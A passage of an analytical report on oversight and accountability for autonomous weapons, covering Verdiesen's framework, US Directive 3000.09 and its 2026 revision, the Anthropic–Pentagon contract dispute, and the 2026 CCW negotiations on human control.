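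One proposal uses if-then rules instead of a single standard of control for all weapons. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a human must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. Verdiesen classes the proposal as socio-technical work because it concerns how people and machines interact.

The criticism is only partly fair. A legislature or treaty meeting would have to adopt rules like these, and a forum needs some standard to judge against. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also lists accountability as a facet of control. But a rule that an operator must be able to override a weapon does not settle who will check, after an attack, whether the operator could in fact have overridden it.

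### Design methods as substitutes for forums

Engineers make many of the choices that determine how a weapon behaves, yet they often have no clear forum to answer to. Verdiesen takes this argument from a 2015 paper by Udo Pesch. Engineers work for the market, the state and science at the same time, and none of these is clearly responsible for questioning them about the values in their designs. As a result, society can judge the moral effects of a technology only after it is in use.

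In hospitals, professional bodies enforce codes of conduct. Engineering has such codes too, but Pesch considers the institutions behind them too weak. Engineers therefore use design methods as substitutes for a forum. These include value sensitive design and constructive technology assessment, which brings wider social concerns into the development of a technology.

By Bovens's definition, these methods are only a partial substitute. People in a design workshop can ask an engineer awkward questions and may judge the answers, but they usually cannot impose consequences, and the design team may have picked them. If the manufacturer later drops a safeguard to save weight, the workshop participants cannot make anyone explain the decision. A procurement agency could, by refusing to pay for the weapon without the safeguard.

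### Checking a drone from outside

Setting observable requirements before a mission and comparing them with what happened is one way to give a forum something to judge. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies this idea to an unarmed military surveillance drone, using a method called the Glass Box.

The method starts with interpretation, in which the people involved turn an abstract value into norms and each norm into testable requirements. For example, lawfulness might lead to a norm against entering closed airspace, and that norm to a requirement that the recorded flight path stay outside certain coordinates. Meeting the requirement "counts as" respecting the norm in that context. A new context needs new norms, so the organisation has to reconsider the risks.

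In the observation stage, people or software test each requirement. Some tests are yes-or-no checks, and others need statistics. The requirements also apply to the drone's operators, who may have to get approval or check the weather.

Verdiesen and colleagues treat the drone as a black box and do not inspect its software. Manufacturers often keep the software secret, and the people who have to follow the checks may lack the training to understand it. The researchers also assume that nobody can contact the drone in flight, perhaps because of jamming.

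In their scenario, the drone must satisfy three norms: stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid an area with an electronic warfare threat. They modelled the procedure as a Coloured Petri Net, a kind of diagram in which tokens move between states as events occur. Before the flight, staff check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable, obtain the boundaries of the three areas, calculate a route and seek approval. If something is missing, the process loops back until someone supplies it. After the flight, staff compare the actual path with the planned one and with the three norms, and record any violation in a debrief report.

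The simulation shows that someone with no knowledge of the software could carry out these checks. Verdiesen and colleagues call it a toy example, and it involved no real drone flights. It also left out the hardest step, deriving norms from values, because it used norms from existing Dutch operational rules.

Flight paths are unusually easy to check. To check a norm such as "attack only combatants", a reviewer would have to find out who the dead were, and the attack may have destroyed the evidence. An enemy who feeds a drone false position signals, however, may also corrupt the record of its flight path. Reviewers would then need an independent source, such as radar.

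Thorough checks also slow operations down. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that staff could make some checks only at random intervals, or change a requirement so that it is easier to observe. If staff check one flight in five at random and the drone enters the restricted zone on two flights, there is a 64% chance that they miss both (0.8²). If they change the requirement, they may end up checking what is easy to measure and lose sight of the value they started with.

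The researchers suggest that the Glass Box could fill the two gaps in the middle column of the grid. In their own example it does not, because nobody can detect a violation or intervene until the drone has landed. In the thesis, Verdiesen also labels the drone the "actor" and the mission debrief the "forum". That does not fit Bovens's definition, because a drone cannot justify its conduct and consequences mean nothing to it. The actor would have to be a person, such as whoever planned or approved the flight. A debrief inside the armed forces is also not an independent institution.

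### The expert panel

The thesis also includes a study of which values matter to experts and whether discussion changes their views. Verdiesen invited 33 people with knowledge of autonomous systems. Fourteen took part, in two online sessions, and 12 gave usable answers. Of those 12, four were researchers, three worked at the Dutch defence ministry, two were policymakers, two came from industry and one came from an NGO.

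The participants read about an autonomous weapon that protects soldiers while they clear a road of bombs. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The participants ranked six options from most to least acceptable, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again.

| Option | Rank before discussion | Rank after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
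| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Identifies three enemy fighters by face with 99% confidence and asks permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Identifies the three fighters by face with 99% confidence and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changes how acceptable people find the options. The evidence is weak, because only two neighbouring options swapped places, most participants said they had not changed their ranking or had not meant to, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. The more informative result is that in both rounds the group ranked every option that left the decision to attack with a person above the two that did not. With 12 participants, this is still only weak evidence of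 what experts in general think.

The participants considered safety, proportionality, responsibility, reliability and explainability relevant, as well as accountability, meaningful human control and predictability. They chose from a list of 16 values that already contained all of these, so the overlap with Roff and Moyes's elements is less striking than it may seem. When asked afterwards what the list lacked, participants named the legal rules of distinction and precaution, among other things.

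### A review that changes the next mission

A forum's findings can improve control only if somebody acts on them. Verdiesen illustrates this with the same road-clearing scenario. The weapon may attack if it identifies the people behind the rock as enemy fighters with 99% confidence. It attacks, and the defence ministry's review finds that the software had identified two of the people with 100% confidence but the third with only 97%. An outside auditing committee then finds that this happened because the software applied the threshold to the group's average.

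The average was exactly 99%, so the software had followed its instructions. In a larger group, the same rule could hide much more doubt. If the software were 100% confident about 99 people and 0% confident about the hundredth, the average would still be 99%.

In the example, the manufacturer corrects the requirement and the modified system undergoes a legal weapon review before anyone uses it again. Verdiesen suggests that weapon review committees follow up such findings, and recommends an international standard for their work. The steps come from a framework for citizen feedback based on World Bank practice, which covers the purpose of the feedback, the people, the process, the tools and the environment.

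The audit finds a real fault, but the corrected rule may still allow attacks as risky as the original one. Suppose the confidence figures are true probabilities and errors are independent. In the original attack, the chance that at least one of the three people was not an enemy fighter was 3%. Under the corrected rule, the weapon could attack three people at 99% each, with about the same chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³). The auditors checked whether the software matched the intended rule, but someone would also have to ask what risk the rule was supposed to limit.

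The example also leaves out part of what defines a forum. The software changes, but nobody has to explain who chose the average or why testing missed it, and nobody faces consequences. The armed forces learn from the mistake without anyone being accountable for it in Bovens's sense.

### Is oversight after the event a form of control?

A review after a strike comes too late to stop it. Defenders of the governance view reply that accountability also affects conduct beforehand, because people behave differently when they expect to be questioned, and because others learn from a forum's judgements what the norms require. Across a series of missions, review also resembles the engineer's feedback loop.

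How much control a review gives depends on its speed. If a review takes 30 days and forces fly ten missions a day with the same weapon, they will fly 300 more missions before the finding can change anything. The Pentagon, for instance, had not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike almost eight months after the attack. Commanders may have learned lessons privately, but outside forums had little to judge. A forum that can suspend the weapon while it investigates has much more control than one that can only report.

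The preventive effect of oversight after the event depends on whether people expect to be questioned. A Dutch commander knows that a report will go to the public prosecutor each time the unit uses a weapon, but an engineer who sets a confidence threshold years before a war may reasonably expect never to be asked about it. Such oversight therefore controls people and their later decisions, and the weapon only indirectly. It cannot replace limits on the weapon or an operator who can stop it.

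### Can a forum understand the system?

Members of a court or parliament will rarely be able to read a weapon's software. The Glass Box lets them judge behaviour that anyone can observe instead, but this shows only that a violation occurred. If a weapon strikes a tractor, outside observers can establish that it broke the rule against attacking civilian objects, but not whether the cause was bad training data, a careless choice of area or a broken sensor, so they may not be able to identify who should explain the strike.

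In the example of the averaged confidence scores, the ministry's review found the 97% score, but the auditors had to examine the technical requirements to learn why the weapon had attacked anyway. A forum therefore needs access to the system's inner workings, or at least to independent experts who have that access. If the manufacturer refuses it, the technical accountability gap remains, however powerful the forum is.

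Experts may also interpret the same information differently. In Verdiesen's panel, military participants thought a 99% confidence figure made the weapon more reliable. A computer vision specialist considered 99% too uncertain and thought the figure made the system harder to understand without improving it. A forum made up only of soldiers might have accepted the figure without questioning it.

### From a grid to practice

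Verdiesen and colleagues sorted existing Dutch military procedures into the grid's cells, so this is not evidence that the Dutch armed forces adopted the framework. In the thesis, Verdiesen applied the framework to one case, using an invented attack and the simulated drone flight, and hoped the work would start a discussion within the defence organisation.

Verdiesen discussed the framework with academic, military and industry experts and revised it in response, but acknowledges that nobody has validated it with a structured scientific method. The case was also tactical, and overseeing a whole campaign might raise other problems. In a useful trial, researchers would give an outside body access to a unit's records during an exercise, plant some violations in those records, and measure how many the body found and how long it took to get the unit to change its conduct.

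## Who can supervise these weapons within a state?

Every state that buys autonomous weapons already employs people who could restrict these weapons or investigate their use. Most of these people work for the ministry that wants the weapons. The table shows what each supervisor can typically do, though powers vary between countries. The last column is a judgement.

| Supervisor | Whom it can question | What it can see | When it acts | What it can impose | Independence |
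|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal weapon reviewers | Developers and intended users | Designs and test results | Before purchase or use | Advice against the weapon, or conditions on its use | Low to moderate |
| Testers and buyers | Manufacturers and programme managers | Trials, and software if the contract allows | Before fielding and after updates | A failed test or withheld payment | Moderate for a separate test office, low for the buying programme |
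| Chain of command | Subordinates | Orders, live reports and logs | At every stage | Orders, discipline, suspension of the weapon | Low |
| Military investigators | Soldiers and officials | Logs, witnesses and secret files | After an incident | Findings and referrals for prosecution | Low to moderate |
| Courts | The parties and witnesses | Evidence the state has to disclose | Usually after harm | Punishment, compensation or an order to stop | High |
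| Parliaments | Ministers and officials | What the ministry discloses | Before, through laws and budgets; after, through inquiries | Laws and spending limits | High in law, less in practice |
| Suppliers | Their customer, during negotiations | Their own tests, often little after delivery | Before a sale or renewal | Refusal to sell, or a claim for breach of contract | Separate from the military, but reliant on its money |

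### Legal weapon reviews

The legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires applies to any new weapon that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The protocol leaves the procedure to each state, but a review usually involves these steps:

1. The programme tells the reviewers what the weapon does, and where and against what forces expect to use it.
2. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one does for blinding lasers.
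3. They ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. For an autonomous weapon, they need its error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them.
4. They consider whether forces could use it as planned while respecting distinction, proportionality and precautions.
5. They advise approval, rejection or approval with conditions, which commanders then have to carry over into their orders.

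When lawyers review an autonomous weapon, the conditions they set on its use matter more than whether they approve it. Because the same software can be far more dangerous in a crowded area than in a quiet one, a lawyer cannot sensibly approve or reject it without specifying where forces may use it. But reviewers normally have no part in operations, so they depend on commanders to enforce the conditions.

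More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but by common estimates only about 20 are known to have a formal review procedure. Others may review weapons without disclosing it, since the protocol doesn't require them to publish anything. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy has required legal reviews since 1974.

Legal review can fall behind software updates. If a review takes 60 days and the developer releases a new version every 14, four newer versions will exist by the time the lawyers approve the one they examined. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance, such as versions whose false-alarm rate stays below 1 in 1,000, and require a fresh review for a new target type. This would shift work to the testers, who would need about 78,000 trials a year to cover 26 versions at about 3,000 failure-free trials each.

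The lawyers who review a weapon usually work for the defence ministry or the armed forces, and their superiors want the weapon. In February 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Although the dismissals were not about weapon reviews, they may make other lawyers more reluctant to advise against a weapon the secretary favours. Even a timid written review has some value, because investigators can later compare it with what commanders did.

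### Testers and buyers

A procurement agency can refuse to pay, which gives it more influence over a manufacturer than most courts have. It can also write oversight into the contract by demanding access to logs, notice of known failures, and a retest after every update. It has to secure these terms before signing, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to agree. But the managers of the buying programme are poor judges of the result, because they are accountable for cost and schedule.

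For that reason, the US Congress created a separate test office in 1983 under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If a cut of that size reduced trials proportionally, an office that could have paid for 3,000 trials could pay for only 1,000. Even with no failures, those trials could show only that the failure rate was below 0.3%, rather than below 0.1%.

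### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, described the January 2023 version as the first major update (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The department, however, said that the core had not changed (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator.

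The central rule of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum. US officials defend this as deliberate flexibility, since a ship's missile defences and a planned air strike leave very different amounts of time for judgement. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate. This matters most to supervisors, because an auditor can check whether a crew had an abort command, but not whether its judgement was "appropriate" unless somebody has first defined the term for that weapon.

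The directive sets some firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. After a software change, testers must check that safety features still work.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Michael Horowitz, the co-author of the automation-bias survey, was then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy. According to the military news site SOFREP, he said that the directive does not ban any particular weapon and that the reviews do not cover laboratory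 work or field experiments.

The directive exempts several groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way
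- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover a system like Patriot, although the speed of a missile attack makes the exemption easy to justify. Exempt weapons still need legal review and testing, but no senior official asks whether the tests resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, which is where the Patriot programme failed.

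The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, so either no programme had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Later official statements were more ambiguous, and Breaking Defense (2023) could not establish whether any weapon had ever gone through the review.

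A review process can influence weapon designers even if no weapon ever goes through it. According to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders had read the old directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. If developers kept a person in the loop to avoid the review, then it changed their designs in a way that no list of reviewed weapons would show. But they could equally have avoided it by describing an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without records of the cases that programmes chose not to submit.

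The senior review therefore lets the department's leaders check their own programmes but provides no oversight of the leaders themselves, who also grant the waivers.

### The 2026 rewrite and the new offices

In June 2026 President Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, ending in September, to review and update Directive 3000.09 (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). No new version appears to have become public by early December, so outsiders can still hold the department only to the 2023 text.

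Tan wants the department to update its definitions, not replace them. The definitions determine which weapons get a senior review. If a new version counted "any tank in this valley" as a specific target group that an operator had selected, a weapon sent to hunt those tanks would become semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. This would happen without any change to the weapon or the review procedure.

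The Pentagon has been reorganising the people who buy and use such weapons. In July Hegseth created a manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to him, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). A November memo is meant to shorten the approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

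The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's organisers want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plan to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January. Their mission statement is about building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems quickly. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes.

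A single command could make accountability easier because Congress would know which general to question. But it would also put the people who equip forces with these weapons and the people who promote their use under one commander, while the office that independently tests weapons shrinks.

### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, so that a secretary could no longer drop them with a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association, it also includes requirements that make the phrase more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or stop them, include fail-safes for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of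 the data and logic behind target selection. The test office would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

The draft also sets up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful provision for oversight, since the Army's testers knew of Patriot's errors and the crews did not. But if only programme offices could read the repository, it would help engineers and leave Congress as dependent on the department as before.

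The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover.

A committee draft is not binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. There is no clear sign that these provisions had got that far by early December. The same draft called for a robotics and autonomous systems command, and the Pentagon's memo of 30 November still treated legislation for its own version of the command as uncertain. Another weakness is that legislators can assign the test office more work in one bill while its budget falls in another.

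### Parliaments in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain has no equivalent of the US senior review, but its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits beforehand. Lawyers at a defence ministry centre carry out the legal reviews.

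A House of Lords committee examined Britain's policy in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) and urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The committee could question ministers in public and make them reply in writing, which is more than the US senior review offers outsiders, but it could not make them change the policy. Without a definition, members of parliament will find it hard to ask how many such weapons Britain has.

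Parliaments depend on what ministries tell them. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed about 70 civilians. The Dutch government publicly confirmed its responsibility only in November 2019, after journalists had identified the strike. Dutch reporting procedures, which appear strong as written, left members of parliament unable to ask the right questions for more than four years.

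### Commanders, investigators and courts

The chain of command is the only supervisor that can act while a weapon is searching for a target. Within hours, a commander can recall the weapon, suspend the whole type, or discipline an officer who ignored the weapon's limits. But the commander wants the mission to succeed and may have approved the attack. Higher headquarters is less directly involved, though it may have set the pace of operations that caused a mistake.

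Internal investigators can question soldiers who are under orders to answer, and can read secret files that no parliament sees. But they may not publish their findings, as with the second Patriot shooting and the Minab strike. An unpublished investigation can still lead to a better weapon, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Criminal courts are the most independent and can impose the most severe penalties, but few cases involving autonomous weapons are likely to suit them. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular person is guilty, which usually means proving what that person knew or intended. Commanders can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but this doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. Prosecution is much simpler when a commander knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town.

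Civil claims face other barriers. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, because US law bars claims arising from the military's combatant activities and the court extended similar protection to the manufacturers. Victims of an autonomous weapon would probably face the same barriers in American courts.

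### Can a supplier set limits?

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to keep a limit on autonomous weapons in its contract terms, and the Pentagon excluded the company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

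In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

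Anthropic based its case on a developer's knowledge of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that the limits came from the model's failure modes, not from doubts about the military's expertise. He added that the company had never objected to particular operations. A lawyer for Anthropic argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

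The government replied that elected leaders and their appointees must decide how to fight. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time. Joel Thayer, who had filed a court brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

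The objection to requiring a company's permission in real time is strong. A company has no public mandate, and a crew under attack cannot wait for company executives to decide. A limit that the company and the buyer agree on before purchase is different, because commanders can plan around it or choose another product.

Anthropic had much less power to supervise than the argument suggested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Each new model had to pass tests by the department and cloud providers before use. Anthropic could have learned of a breach only from someone else. It had no technical means of enforcing its terms, and its main sanction was to stop supplying the models. Hegseth told the company that he had many other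 vendors who had never raised such concerns. If a customer can respond to one supplier's limits by giving the contract to a rival, those limits will last only if rival suppliers insist on them too.

An "any lawful use" clause also leaves the department's own lawyers and testers to judge whether a particular model is reliable enough to use lawfully, because the law of armed conflict does not ban autonomous weapons as such. Congress could settle part of this question by enacting a limit, which would apply to every supplier and bind the department even under such a clause.

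The courts have split on the exclusion itself. Anthropic brought separate cases because the department had used two different statutes (Anthropic, 2026). In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also stated in her order that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. She found that the required letters to congressional committees had not described what less intrusive measures the department considered.

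On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. The department's fear makes most sense for future versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, since the company could not change a deployed version.

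On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

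## What have governments agreed that human control requires?

A court or auditor needs a standard to judge whether humans kept control of a weapon, but national policies rarely supply one. The US directive, for example, does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The closest equivalent to an international standard is a set of elements that the CCW's expert group, the GGE, negotiated between 2024 and 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) describes the result as a non-binding text agreed by the convention's 128 member states.

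The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote the elements as a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 contains wording that the delegations had provisionally agreed on, with the understanding that no part would be final until the whole text was final.

### The measures in the December 2025 text

The December text divides autonomous weapons into two tiers. It prohibits using those that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. States may use all other autonomous weapons, subject to measures that keep humans in control.

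Because of the words "and limited", an accurate forecast of harm is not enough to make a mission lawful. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a commander who sent a weapon into an area with 196 civilian objects could anticipate about four wrong attacks. The commander would also have to limit that harm, for instance by choosing the quieter area.

For the permitted weapons, the CCW GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with international law, and listed measures to achieve it. The table sorts the main measures. The entries in the second and third columns are judgements. An "outsider" is someone with no part in the weapons programme, such as a parliamentary auditor.

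| Measure | Kind of requirement | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics | Organisational | Who approved the mission, but hardly how carefully |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Engineering and organisational | Whether limits existed, and whether recorded strikes stayed within them |
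| No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Engineering | Little, without access to the software |
| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation | Engineering | A demonstration on a test range, ideally under jamming |
| Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects | Engineering and organisational | Where strikes landed, and what they hit if evidence survives |
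| Legal reviews, repeated after significant modifications | Institutional | Whether a review took place |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Engineering | The number of trials, the failures and the conditions |
| Training and instructions for commanders and operators | Organisational | Course materials and results in exercises |
| Steps against automation bias and biased data | Engineering and organisational | Error rates in experiments with operators |
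| Understandable interfaces | Engineering | Whether operators can explain what a display means |
| Individual accountability and internal investigation of incidents | Institutional | Whether an investigating body exists, and its findings if published |

Nearly every check in the last column depends on documents held by the armed forces, and none of the measures obliges a state to show them to anyone outside. States must have effective "internal" mechanisms for investigating incidents, but the text only encourages them to exchange legal review practices voluntarily. Governance writers want an actor to answer to a body that can impose consequences, so the institutional measures would satisfy few of them.

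The list also includes no duty to keep logs, so a state could set up the required investigating body without giving it any record of what the weapon had detected.

The wording also makes some duties firmer than others. States "must" ensure individual accountability and investigate possible violations, but they "should" limit a weapon's targets, make sure they can deactivate it and train its operators. This is probably because existing law already covers accountability and investigation. For human control, though, the order is backwards, because the duties that apply while someone could still prevent a strike are weaker than those that apply afterwards.

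Several measures use qualifiers without setting a threshold. Deactivation has to be "timely", users must be able to anticipate effects "adequately", and states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute in which to hold fire, but lacked the information to use that time. Many people would call a minute timely, and an auditor with only this text would have no basis for saying it was too short.

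### What changed in 2026

The Chair circulated a new rolling text on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. On 11 August he sent delegations further suggestions that did not replace the draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the opening meeting on 31 August. A revised draft followed on 3 September. Delegates adopted the final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September, after the Chair had stopped the clock on the official last day.

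The table compares the drafts on the points that changed most. Paragraph numbering differs between drafts, so the same measure can appear under different numbers.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Included | Absent | The ICRC asked states to restore the limit on targets |
| Ban on making or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Included (paragraph 34) | Chair removed it on 3 September |
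| Limit on number of engagements | Included | Included | Chair had proposed deletion in August, and states disagreed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | None of these terms | Included (39c) | Still in the draft of 3 September, absent from the final report |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Included | Absent from the final report |
| Design and development | Included | Included | Absent from the final report |
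| Human authorisation for changed parameters | "Significant" changes | "Substantial" changes | "Material" changes on 3 September, still covered on 4 September |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | Included | A "must" on 4 September, within each state's existing obligations |

Two important provisions were dropped before the final day, which received most of the press coverage. The limit to military objects within a perimeter was removed before July, and the Chair removed the ban on manufacture and transfer on 3 September.

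The December version of that ban would have stopped states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate asked on 2 September whether this was meant to resemble the absolute bans on weapons of mass destruction, and warned that if it was not, the group was creating a new standard whose scope it had not worked out. The Chair concluded that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he left the matter to future negotiations.

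Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer of such weapons and their diversion to other users. A ban on transfer would have given export officials a reason to stop a sale years before somebody had the weapon and a ban on use could apply.

The final report drops predictability and reliability, as has been reported, which makes it weaker on this point than the drafts of July and 3 September. But neither word appears in the provisional agreement of the previous December, so the report is no weaker than that agreement on this point. It is weaker than the agreement on ethical considerations, which the agreement included and the report omits.

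The wording on legal reviews became firmer. The December text used "should", but a few hours before adoption Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph among those using "must". She added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the stronger verb adds no obligation for a state like Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol that requires reviews.

### Who removed the safeguards on the last day?

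The most detailed account comes from a Washington Post report of 26 September, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the talks, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). On the last day, American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for almost 15 hours, with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets that AI had identified.

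*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese account of the same Post report, adds that the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up. The United States and Russia each sent about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as other delegations had.

These two accounts share one source, so they do not confirm each other. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), published almost three weeks before the Post's report, also reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It lists the loss of language on predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and design and development. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, accused the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express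 Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots both campaign for a treaty, but their account is consistent with the Post's.

Other evidence is consistent with this. UNODA's published programme shows no formal session on the Friday morning, and the public meeting that afternoon ended with the Chair sending delegates to another room for the evening. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that day that opposition from the United States and Russia had put agreement in doubt. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six governments seeking support for its position on the draft. One of the diplomats took this as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus.

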